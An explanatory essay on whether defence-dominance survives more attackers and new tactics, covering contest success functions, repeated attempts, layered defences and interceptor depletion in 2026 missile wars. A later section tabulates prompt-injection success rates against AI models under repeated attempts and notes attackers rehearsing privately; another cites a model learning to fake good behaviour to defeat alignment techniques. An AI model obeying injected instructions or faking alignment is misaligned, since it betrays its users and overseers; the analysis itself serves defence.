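# Whether defence-dominance holds as attacker numbers and tactics change

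## What defence-dominance means and what it holds fixed

The offence-defence balance measures how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance or degree of success. The first writers to use the idea applied it only to capturing territory by defeating an army, but it has since spread to other kinds of conflict, especially computer security. A balance is defence-dominant when attack requires so much more investment than defence that attacks mostly fail or nobody tries them. People usually judge this by looking at attacks of a certain size, from attackers they know, using methods they have seen. Whether defence would still dominate if any of these changed is a separate and harder question.

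Suppose a warship carries ten interceptors, each with a nine-in-ten chance of destroying the missile it targets. If an enemy fires ten missiles and the ship sends one interceptor against each, on average it destroys nine and one hits. If the enemy fires a hundred missiles and the ship has a hundred interceptors, it still stops nine in ten, but ten missiles hit. If the ship still has only ten interceptors, it destroys nine missiles and ninety-one hit. If the enemy instead fires ten missiles with decoys that cut each interceptor's chance to one in two, five hit. The initial nine-in-ten rate is therefore not enough to predict how many missiles will hit once the enemy changes its numbers or tactics.

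### From relative ease to a ratio

Most accounts go back to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 separated two senses in which attacking can be easier than defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes both. The first concerns investment, meaning how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defence. The second concerns timing, meaning how much a side gains by moving first. Defence can have the advantage in one sense but not the other. A warship might be nearly untouchable at sea with its crew at their stations, but helpless if the first strike catches it in port. Most later writers have used the investment sense.

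Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offence-defence balance as a ratio of investments in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million and stays on the defensive, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Lynn-Jones's ratio is the same whatever the defender spends, but Glaser and Kaufmann's can change if the defender deploys more. Garfinkel and Dafoe remark that Glaser and Kaufmann do not draw attention to this.

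Quoting a ratio of 3:1 without giving a level of spending assumes that scaling both sides equally changes nothing. If $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $300 million must just offset $100 million. The warship is a counterexample. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The ratio is 1:1 in both fights, but a ship that can take one hit and not ten sinks only in the larger one.

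The fixed ratio also assumes that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, and that spending alone decides which. An attacker with $2.9 million always loses, and one with $3.1 million always wins. This may be a tolerable simplification for the conquest of a country, but it is a poor one for hacking a power grid to disrupt it, where the damage comes in degrees and luck plays a part.

Even so, the ratio captures a real benefit of a strong defence. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, considers two states whose force ratio flips from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, the reversal matters little, since neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the first state could conquer the second before the reversal, and the second could conquer the first after it. A defence-dominant balance can therefore absorb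 quite large changes in the attacker's numbers, but only up to a limit. If an attacker needs 3:1 and starts with equal forces, it still fails after doubling them but succeeds after quadrupling them, and this generously assumes that the required ratio stays the same as the forces grow.

Van Evera notes that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. He reserves "defense dominant" for cases where conquest is very difficult.

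### The contest success function

To drop both assumptions behind the fixed ratio, Garfinkel and Dafoe adapt a device that economists use to study competition, the contest success function. Write A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's and S for how well the attack goes. Then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success the attacker can expect. The function covers every pair of investments, so it contains the answer to "what if both sides double?" as well as to "what if only the attacker does?"

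Each variable can be defined in several ways. For an invasion, S might be the area the attacker captures, the economic value of that area, or whether the attacker wins. Investments might be measured in dollars, in capabilities (armies count "armored division equivalents", which adjust for the quality of a force), or in the utility each side gives up by investing. Strategists often most want to know the utility, but it is hard to measure. Dollars are easier to count but may need further assumptions before they bear on the strategic question. The choice of S can also reverse the conclusion. If the attack on the warship grows from ten missiles to a hundred and its interceptors keep pace, the share of missiles that hit stays the same, but the number of hits rises tenfold.

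Garfinkel and Dafoe then define two measures of the balance. The first is ratio-for-success. Fix a level of success S\*, find the smallest attacking investment that reaches it, and divide the defender's investment by that:

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

They put the defender on top so that a larger number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third.

The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, works the opposite way round. Fix the ratio R\* of the defender's investment to the attacker's, and ask how well the attacker does:

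success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R\*, D)

The pair generalises two measures that Van Evera had offered for conquest. The first is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquering its target. The second is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources.

Both measures are now functions of D, so they can rise or fall as the two sides grow. A fixed ratio is the special case in which they stay flat. Growth on both sides helps the attacker when a measure rises with D and the defender when it falls. In some conflicts a measure rises and then falls, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

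The warship shows how the measures behave. Its numbers come from a simple model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, which Garfinkel and Dafoe adopt. The defender spreads D interceptors evenly over A missiles, each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. When D/A is a whole number,

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.9 and Q is 1. With equal numbers on both sides, success-from-a-ratio is a tenth of D, so the attacker expects one hit against ten interceptors and ten hits against a hundred. For ratio-for-success, suppose the attacker wants one expected hit. Against ten interceptors that takes ten missiles, a ratio of 1 interceptor per missile. Against a hundred interceptors, fifty missiles produce half an expected hit and a hundred produce ten, so the attacker needs between fifty and a hundred missiles,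 and the ratio is between 1 and 2. By both measures, attack becomes easier as the numbers grow, even though each interceptor is as effective as before.

### More attackers

"More attackers" can mean more units in one attack, more attempts over time, or more independent actors, and a defence may hold against one of these but fail against another.

The simplest case is a single attack with more units, such as the warship facing a hundred missiles at once. A increases, D may or may not increase with it, and F determines the result.

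When attempts are spread over several rounds, a function for a single round is not enough, because the result also depends on what each round leaves behind. Suppose the enemy sends its hundred missiles in ten raids of ten. If the ship restocks after every raid, it takes ten hits. If it cannot restock, it takes one hit in the first raid and ninety in the rest, the same total of ninety-one as in the mass attack with ten interceptors. Both sides can also learn over time. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has only one round, so it cannot represent reinforcements, successive waves or repeated salvos. They conjecture that further rounds would not usually change the pattern of scaling, but say they have not explored this in depth, so for now a result about one battle is weak evidence about a long campaign.

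An increase in the number of independent actors is the hardest change to fit into the formula. Ten navies with ten missiles each might amount to one attack of a hundred missiles or ten attacks of ten. Neither calculation includes the fact that each navy decides for itself whether to attack, how, and for what purpose. A defence is dominant partly because it deters many possible attackers. The expected losses that deter a cautious state may not deter a reckless one, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one is reckless or has found a method the others missed.

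Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between dyadic and systemic balances. A dyadic balance holds between two particular actors, such as England and France. A systemic balance describes a typical or idealised pair within a larger system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. The systemic balance can favour defence even if a few actual pairs do not, and adding actors to the system adds more of these exceptions without changing the typical pair.

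### New tactics and weak points

A new tactic, such as the decoys, replaces the function, whereas extra missiles move the ship to another point on the same function. Garfinkel and Dafoe make a similar distinction among the effects of technology. Technology can create a new form of conflict with its own balance, as it did with cyberattacks. It can also change F for an existing form of conflict. The conventional view is that an invader of a given relative size would have done better in Europe with the weapons of the mid-nineteenth century than with those of the early twentieth. Many historians think people failed to foresee the trench warfare of the First World War because they hadn't noticed that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence. Finally, technology can raise A and D without changing F. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that analysts have neglected this last effect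 and that it will matter more as conflict becomes more automated, because an extra copy of a program costs so little.

Whether a change counts as a new function F or a larger A depends on the units used to measure A. Suppose the price of an attack drone halves. If A is measured in drones, the same budget now buys twice as much A, and F is unchanged. If A is measured in dollars, the same A now achieves more, so F has changed. Either unit is valid, but mixing them counts the price drop twice. Garfinkel and Dafoe use capability units when they discuss tools that find software flaws, so they treat a better tool as a larger investment.

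An attacker can also do better without new weapons or extra units by choosing where to strike. A local defensive advantage is the defender's edge at a single point of attack when both sides are equally strong there. Such advantages are common. For example, advancing soldiers are more exposed than soldiers behind cover, and a software flaw that both sides have found is of little use to the attacker because the defender can fix it. But the success of the whole defence also depends on the attack surface (all the points or routes by which an attack could succeed), on coverage (how much of that surface the defender protects, and how strongly), and on how the results at the separate points combine.

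A walled town with ten gates might hold nine so firmly that nobody gets through them, and leave the tenth open. Raiders who choose a gate at random fail nine times in ten, just like the missiles, and that rate stays the same if ten times as many come. A raider who knows about the open gate succeeds every time, however strong the other nine are. So two defences with the same record can have quite different weaknesses. The ship can run out of interceptors, while the town is vulnerable to anyone who learns which gate is open.

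### Is the concept too vague to use?

The political scientist Jack Levy objected that the offence-defence balance is too vague a concept to be useful, and the differences between the definitions above support him. Jervis included the advantage of striking first, which later writers mostly set aside. Lynn-Jones counted only investment. Van Evera included geography, social structure and diplomacy as well as weapons and doctrine, so by his definition the balance can shift towards defence when a state gains an ally, even if no weapons change. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether defence has the advantage, because they define the balance differently.

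The best reply is that an offence-defence balance exists only relative to a stated objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argue. They suggest that most histories of how "the" balance has shifted over the centuries are really about European states trying to capture territory. Glaser and Kaufmann address the related complaint that the balance can't be measured, and argue that critics have exaggerated the difficulty.

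The reply seems right, but it limits what a verdict of defence-dominance covers. A verdict specific to one objective, form of conflict and set of actors does not cover cases where any of these differs, and those are the cases in dispute when attackers multiply or change their methods. F also remains hard to measure, because it covers every pair of investments and the historical record contains only a few. Those few are a biased sample, since attackers who expected to fail mostly did not attack.

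Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* gives an example of a properly specified verdict. They assess drones in Taiwan's defence against China by four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment. They argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's position by increasing attrition, complicating logistics and raising uncertainty before a conflict starts. But they say this advantage depends on conditions that include cost-effective procurement, production that can withstand disruption, and a military doctrine that adapts. The last two concern what the defender can keep doing once the attacks have begun, which a ratio of forces on the first day doesn't measure.

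## Many attempts against a defence that stops most of them

Attackers who fail can often try again, and other attackers can try after them. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that one result has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is therefore

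1 − (1 − p)^N

If a defence stops 99 of every 100 attempts, p is 0.01. Ten attempts then give the attackers about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give them 63%, and 460 give them 99%. These figures assume that the defence works as well on the 460th attempt as on the first, but a defence that relies on interceptors may have run out of them by then.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the total risk depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, p must fall to about a tenth of its old value to keep the risk the same. A defender who stops 99% of attempts faces a 63% risk from a hundred of them. To keep the risk at that level, the defender must stop 99.9% of attempts when there are a thousand and 99.99% when there are ten thousand.

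### Harms that add up and harms that need happen only once

A bank that stops 99% of fraudulent payments loses money on the rest. If fraudsters make ten times as many attempts, the bank loses ten times as much, but no single payment ruins it. A low success rate may also be enough to make fraud unprofitable. If an attempt costs the fraudster $2 and a success brings in $100, then at a 1% success rate each attempt loses a dollar on average, and more attempts increase the loss. Cheaper attempts remove this protection. If each attempt costs ten cents, the fraudster gains an average of ninety cents per attempt and has an incentive to make as many as possible.

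Other harms need to happen only once. A spy who has copied a secret file gains little by copying it again, so the owner cares about the chance of any success at all, which the formula gives. A few attempts by skilled attackers can be as dangerous as many by clumsy ones. The chance of at least one success is about 65% for ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance each, and about 63% for a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) contrasts armed forces, which may face a small number of highly skilled attackers, with companies that hold valuable data and face a large number of less skilled ones.

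### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom considers an extreme case of a single decisive success. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs, which turned out to be hard to build, could have been made by anyone with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

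Bostrom describes several ways in which this could happen. The one that depends on the number of attackers is his Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a small group of people, the "apocalyptic residual", would almost certainly use it to devastate civilisation. They would do so out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity, even if it badly harmed them too. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. N will therefore be large once everyone has the means, even if almost everyone is harmless.

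Whether 8,000 attempts would devastate civilisation depends on what each could do. If each could destroy one city, Bostrom supposes that it would take hundreds of successful attempts. Police who stopped 99% of them would leave eighty ruined cities, which is horrifying but might fall short of his threshold. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the same police would be close to useless. To keep the chance of even one release below 1%, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom thinks that civilisation would probably last only a few years even if making such a weapon took a semi-skilled team of five a year.

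He doubts that reducing N would help much. Nobody knows how many willing people a given technology would require, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by less than a third of one order of magnitude, so he guesses that it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Deterrence fails too, because these people would act even if they were certain of capture. What remains is to lower p, and this leads him to preventive policing with intensive surveillance. (He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.)

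Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the residual is not a fixed set of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it, and warns that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise more, even with good intentions. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so the size of the effect is conjecture. But he does identify a gap in the argument, since a policy that lowers p might raise N. Bostrom himself notes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer, so an estimate of N for a mild harm can't be reused for a terrible one.

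### What another layer is worth

Missing only one attempt in 800,000 is more than anyone can expect of a single defence. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means arranging several imperfect defences so that an attack must get past them all. If each of L layers leaks a share q of the attacks that reach it, and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

p = q^L

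People often recommend layers, but "nobody says what a layer is worth", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By the formula, two layers with q = 0.1 let through one attack in a hundred, three let through one in a thousand, and six let through one in a million, so each additional layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. At q = 0.5, offsetting the same increase takes a little over three layers. The number of layers the defender needs still grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

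That is the best news for defenders in this whole area. The attackers have to multiply while the defender only has to add.

### Layers that fail together

Layered defences protect much less if the layers don't fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

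Real layers of defence are only partly independent, and people tend to overestimate how independent they are. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several teams could make software reliable by writing separate programs to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different AI models grow more correlated as the models become more capable. Three AI monitors from different companies may therefore provide less protection than three independent layers would.

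How much correlation between layers weakens a defence depends on the form it takes. Lohn's 2019 paper represents it by a factor f, which raises the leakage of every layer after the first from q to fq. If q is 0.1 and f is 5, each extra layer stops only half of what reaches it, so offsetting ten times as many attempts takes over three more layers instead of one. Leakage still falls towards zero as the defender adds layers.

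A shared weakness can be worse than that. Suppose one attack in a thousand uses a stolen administrator's password that opens every layer. Three independent layers that each let through a tenth of other attacks (q = 0.1) let through one in a thousand of them, so about two attacks in a thousand succeed in total. A fourth layer reduces the total to 1.1 in a thousand, but adding more layers can't bring it below one in a thousand. If word of the password gets around, every attacker will use it and the layers will stop none of them.

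It can therefore make sense to add a layer that misses more attacks rather than one that misses fewer, if its misses overlap less with those of the existing defence. Suppose the existing defence misses 10% of attacks. A new layer that misses only 5%, all of which the existing defence also misses, reduces the total to 5%. A layer that misses 20%, independently of the existing defence, reduces it to 2%.

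Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one. They find that the easiest techniques to apply share almost all their weaknesses. For example, training a model on human ratings, training it on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model could all fail if the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They see more promise in combining debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with methods that alter a model's internal representations, because the two fail under largely different conditions. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about how the techniques work, not on measured failure rates.

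### Intelligent attackers at large scales

Most large attacks on computers today repeat a single attack. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, tries the same thing each time, and a target that stops it once will usually stop it every time, so a million such attempts on one target count as roughly one in the formula. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, written for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), Lohn (2026) asks what would change if AI agents could make every attempt different or learn from their failures.

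He begins with a "blockade", in which the defender hopes that at least one layer stops each attack. Combining the two formulas above, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − q^L)^N

Lohn gives every defence the same failure rate, q. This is a cautious choice because, for a given average failure rate, an attack is most likely to get through all the layers when their rates are equal. A defender facing five attackers can keep the risk of any breach at one in a thousand with ten defences that each fail 43% of the time. If the number of attackers grows 200,000-fold, to a million, the same formula requires about two and a half times as many defences of that quality (about 25), or ten that each fail about 13% of the time.

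In Lohn's "delay" strategy, attackers eventually get through each layer, and the defender tries to find and remove them before they get through the last one. If the defender detects intruders at a rate λ, and getting past a layer takes a time τ, an attacker passes one layer unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ) and all L layers with probability e^(−λτL). If detection takes as long on average as getting past one layer, about 20 layers keep the risk that any attempt succeeds at one in a thousand against a million attempts, and about 35 layers keep it there against a trillion.

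This version also separates two effects of speed. If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, the chance of passing a layer stays the same, but attackers fit more attempts into a month. To offset a millionfold speed-up, the defender needs about fourteen more layers. A speed-up on only one side is far more serious. If attackers double their speed while detection stays the same, each attempt against twenty layers becomes about 22,000 times more likely to succeed.

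Lohn thinks it is hard to say which side will gain speed. Programs already scan networks automatically, and an attacker who sends phishing emails faster still has to wait for someone to open them. Defenders can slow things down by requiring human approval or locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

His last model drops the independence of attempts. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker, who can go on to the next. In the worst case each defence holds exactly once, and L defences take only 2L attempts. More generally, if each attempt breaks the current defence with probability q, an attacker fails L(1 − q)/q times on average before getting through them all. But each attempt also carries a chance d of detection, after which the defender removes the attacker and repairs everything. When q and d are small, Lohn concludes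 that N attackers leave the defence viable if

Ld/q − ln(N) > 1

preferably with a few units to spare. The logarithm means that modest improvements in the number of defences, their strength or the rate of detection can again offset huge increases in N. In his example, 100,000 attackers face fifteen defences, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, and each has a 5% chance of detection. He puts the risk of any breach below 5%, and says that doubling the number of defences would cut it to about one in a hundred million.

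These figures look much too low. At each defence, the attacker is about as likely to break it first as to set off detection first. Getting past fifteen defences is therefore like winning fifteen coin tosses, which happens about once in 33,000 tries, so around three of the 100,000 attackers should succeed. Lohn puts the risk of any attacker succeeding below 5% because he gives every attacker the average number of failures, which is nineteen per defence. In a large group, some attackers will be lucky enough to fail far less often, and they are the ones who get through. It takes a little over twenty defences to bring the risk below 5%, and thirty to bring it to roughly one in ten thousand. His main result still holds, because each defence removes about half of the attackers who reach it, but the margin of safety is much smaller than he suggests.

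Some of Lohn's other assumptions favour the attackers. For example, when the defender catches one intruder and patches the flaw, the model leaves out the benefit of shutting out everyone else who was using it. Other assumptions favour the defender, including that attackers never share what they have learned and, most importantly, that the defences remain independent of one another. It is hard to find more than twenty defences that fail for unrelated reasons, especially as each may also slow down the people who work behind it. Lohn acknowledges that a web service exposed to the internet may have only a few lines of defence.

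### What failed attempts change

Tests of AI systems give some idea of how far real attempts are from being independent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, hoping it will obey them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives later figures for several models, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column below applies the repeated-attempts formula to the single-attempt success rate.

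| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps the attacker a great deal in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are easier to hijack than others. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, early attempts succeed on the easy ones and later attempts mostly fail on the rest. In the extreme case, where 5% of targets always give way and 95% never do, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a million. The formula then overstates the risk to a typical target, but the weak targets give way on the first attempt. The setting also matters. VentureBeat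 reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment.

A failed attempt on a benchmark does the attacker no harm. In a real attack, failure may show the defender which flaw to fix or lead to the attacker's arrest, making later attempts less likely to succeed or to happen at all. But attackers also learn from failure what doesn't work, and they can often do this in private, by buying a copy of the product and practising on it until they find an attack that works. The defender then sees only the final attempt. Whether repetition favours the attacker therefore depends a good deal on whether the defender sees the failures.

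Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. This record is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a small chance of success per attempt. If each attempt had one chance in 2,000 and the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, and the next 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show by testing alone that a defence would probably survive a million attempts, testers would have to make several million of their own.

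## Running out of interceptors: missile and drone defence

Each interceptor can destroy at most one missile, and firing it leaves the defender with one fewer. A missile defence may therefore stop most early attacks but hardly any later ones. This weakness mattered a great deal in 2026, in both the war between the United States and Iran and Russia's war against Ukraine.

### What more missiles do

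The Washburn and Kress model, which supplied the numbers for the warship, describes a single salvo:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

As before, A missiles face D interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. In the table, P is 0.8 and Q is 1.

| Missiles | Interceptors | Interceptors per missile | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
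| 100 | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 8 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 40 |
| 200 | 525 | 2 or 3 | 4 |

Doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the hits, but doubling only the missiles multiplies the hits by ten, because there are twice as many missiles and each faces half as many interceptors. To hold the hits at four against 200 missiles, the defender needs 525 interceptors, sending three at each of 125 missiles and two at each of the other 75. That is 325 more interceptors than the 200 needed against 100 missiles.

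Growth on both sides would eventually help the defender if enough interceptors could block every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible. Interceptors packed closely enough to do so would get in each other's way and might destroy one another, and a ship can store and launch only so many. They therefore expect growth on both sides to favour the attacker throughout in missile defence, whereas in a ground invasion it eventually favours the defender.

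Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about swarms of drones. A defending drone could hover in a fixed area, coordinate with its neighbours and engage several intruders in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might fill the airspace around a target. They call this plausible but far from certain. Their argument also matters less if guns or other weapons turn out to stop most of the attacking drones.

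The formula leaves out time, which can matter as much as numbers. Suppose the defender can fire one interceptor at each missile, then fire again only at those that survive. Against a hundred missiles, the first hundred interceptors leave twenty, and twenty more leave four. Firing in pairs from the start would take 200 interceptors to get the same result, instead of 120. Slow drones often allow a second shot, but ballistic missiles rarely do because they come down so fast. Russia's Iskander reaches targets in Ukraine within a few minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Ukraine out of stock, allies in a queue*. Defenders typically fire at least two interceptors at each incoming missile to improve their odds, according to an earlier Hindustan Times article on the interceptor shortage.

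### Saturation and magazine depth

A saturation attack presents more threats at once than the defence can engage. The limit may be the number of interceptors ready to fire or the number of targets the radars can handle. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), for example, is an American system that hits ballistic missiles high above the ground. *Last Rounds?*, an assessment of American munitions by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that one THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each. If the crew fires two interceptors at each missile, the battery can engage 24 missiles before it has to reload. It could not engage a 25th that arrived at the same time, even if there were more interceptors in the depot.

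The formula also changes once missiles outnumber interceptors, because each extra missile then adds a full hit. Two hundred interceptors with P at 0.8 destroy 160 missiles on average, so an attack with 300 missiles produces an average of 140 hits.

Saturation is hard to detect in records of real attacks. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* analyses Russian launches against Ukraine from September 2022 to October 2024, when Ukraine shot down or diverted 84.1% of missiles and drones. The type of weapon predicted the result better than the number launched that day. Modest increases in number made little difference, but salvos of more than about 150 seemed to matter more. The data mostly give the day of each launch but not the time, so they can't show which weapons arrived together. They also come from Ukrainian military reports, and both militaries have reasons to exaggerate or conceal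 their results.

Magazine depth is the number of engagements a defence can sustain before it runs out of interceptors. A saturated battery can fight again once it reloads, but an army with no interceptors left must wait for more to be built or donated. The Heritage Foundation (2026), another Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would run out of interceptors in the first few days of a war if China attacked American bases with even a fraction of its missiles. It calculates that defending those bases would take more than 19,000 latest-model Patriot interceptors, or about 7,000 if the United States took steps to reduce demand. Patriot is the main American defence against ballistic missiles nearing their targets, and 19 countries use it.

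### The anti-ballistic missile debate

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one more attack, divided by what that attack cost the attacker. American strategists argued about it from the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors against nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, believed the Soviet Union could offset a large defence by building more missiles, and that both countries would end up spending more without being safer. In 1967 he announced only a thin defence, aimed mainly at the much smaller force that China might build.

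The attacker's costs fell further when engineers put several warheads on one missile. The American Minuteman III, in service from 1970, could send three warheads to separate targets. American planners wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, so those defences encouraged the growth in warheads that would defeat them. A in the formula then has to count warheads rather than missiles. A defender who fires two interceptors at each warhead needs six for every missile, while the attacker pays for only one rocket. The advantage reverses if the defender can hit the missile before it releases its warheads, because one successful interception then stops all three.

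Supporters of missile defence replied that it could stop a small attack or an accidental launch even if it couldn't stop a large one. They also had a good argument for using it to protect missile silos instead of cities. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of a hundred silos, and the defender needs only twenty silos to survive in order to retaliate. If interceptors never missed, forty of them could save twenty silos. An attacker who doesn't know which twenty are defended has to add a hundred warheads, one for each silo, and the defender can offset them with twenty more interceptors. Real interceptors do miss, but the exchange can still favour the defender, who has to save only some of the silos and can keep the choice secret. This approach doesn't suit cities, because no defender would want to leave eighty out of a hundred unprotected.

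In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with a hundred interceptors at each. They reduced the limit to one site per country in 1974. The only American site, in North Dakota, protected missile silos, and the United States closed it in 1976 after less than a year of full operation.

President Reagan revived the idea of a wide missile shield in 1983. Two years later his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze said that a shield would have to work, survive attacks on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin. The last condition means that the extra defence needed to offset one more missile must cost less than the missile. If it costs more, the attacker can keep building until the defender falls behind or runs out of money.

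In the first table, a defender who wants to hold the hits at four needs 325 more interceptors when the attack grows from 100 missiles to 200. To meet the test, each interceptor must therefore cost less than about 31% of the price of a missile. If the defender accepts eight hits, 200 more interceptors are enough, and each can cost up to half as much as a missile.

A defence can fail Nitze's test and still be worth using. Spending $8 million to stop a cheap missile makes sense if the missile would otherwise destroy a power station worth hundreds of millions. The test assesses whether the defender can win a long competition in building weapons. Once a missile is in the air, the decision to intercept it should depend on the value of its target and whether the defender will need the interceptors more later.

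### Two-thirds of the Patriots in five months

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone about $50,000, according to Korte (2026). Firing one Patriot at a drone gives a cost-exchange ratio of 80 to 1, and firing two gives 160 to 1. The comparison became popular after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, but it exaggerates how badly US forces managed their interceptors. CSIS found that US forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so in the first days of the war. US forces used Patriots mainly against ballistic missiles, where there was no good substitute.

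Even so, the defence could not have sustained interceptions at anything near the early rate of fire. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. At two interceptors per ballistic missile, the defence would have needed 1,000 for those four days. If Iran had kept up that rate until the ceasefire on day 39, it would have fired almost 4,900 ballistic missiles, and the defence would have needed about 9,750 interceptors, more than three times the combined American stock of Patriots and THAADs. Instead, by CSIS's count, ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90% after a week and drone launches by 83%.

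The exact stocks are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and reported use. It changed some of its baselines during the year. The April figures below come from *Last Rounds?*, as reported by Fox News and Responsible Statecraft. The July figures come from a later CSIS analysis, which Korte and Army Times (2026) reported after fighting had resumed.

| Date of estimate | Patriots used | THAAD stock before the war | THAADs used |
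|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1,060 to 1,430, at least 45% of the stock | 360 | more than 53%, and up to 290 |
| July 2026 | about 65%, leaving 759 to 827 | 452 | about 38%, leaving 234 to 278 |

The apparent improvement in THAAD comes from the higher baseline. New budget documents may explain part of the change. In April CSIS expected no THAAD deliveries before 2027, but Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that updated schedules showed some already arriving. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, also from late July, says that the United States had used about half of each type. These percentages are therefore rough, but by every estimate the war used a large part of both stocks.

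The defence succeeded by the standard that matters most to a commander, because the forces under attack could carry on fighting. In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* described interception rates as high, though not perfect, without giving a percentage. Some attacks got through, caused casualties and did extensive damage to bases, but they did not diminish American and allied operations. The losses were still serious, and Hindustan Times lists radars, command centres, early-warning aircraft and refuelling tankers among them.

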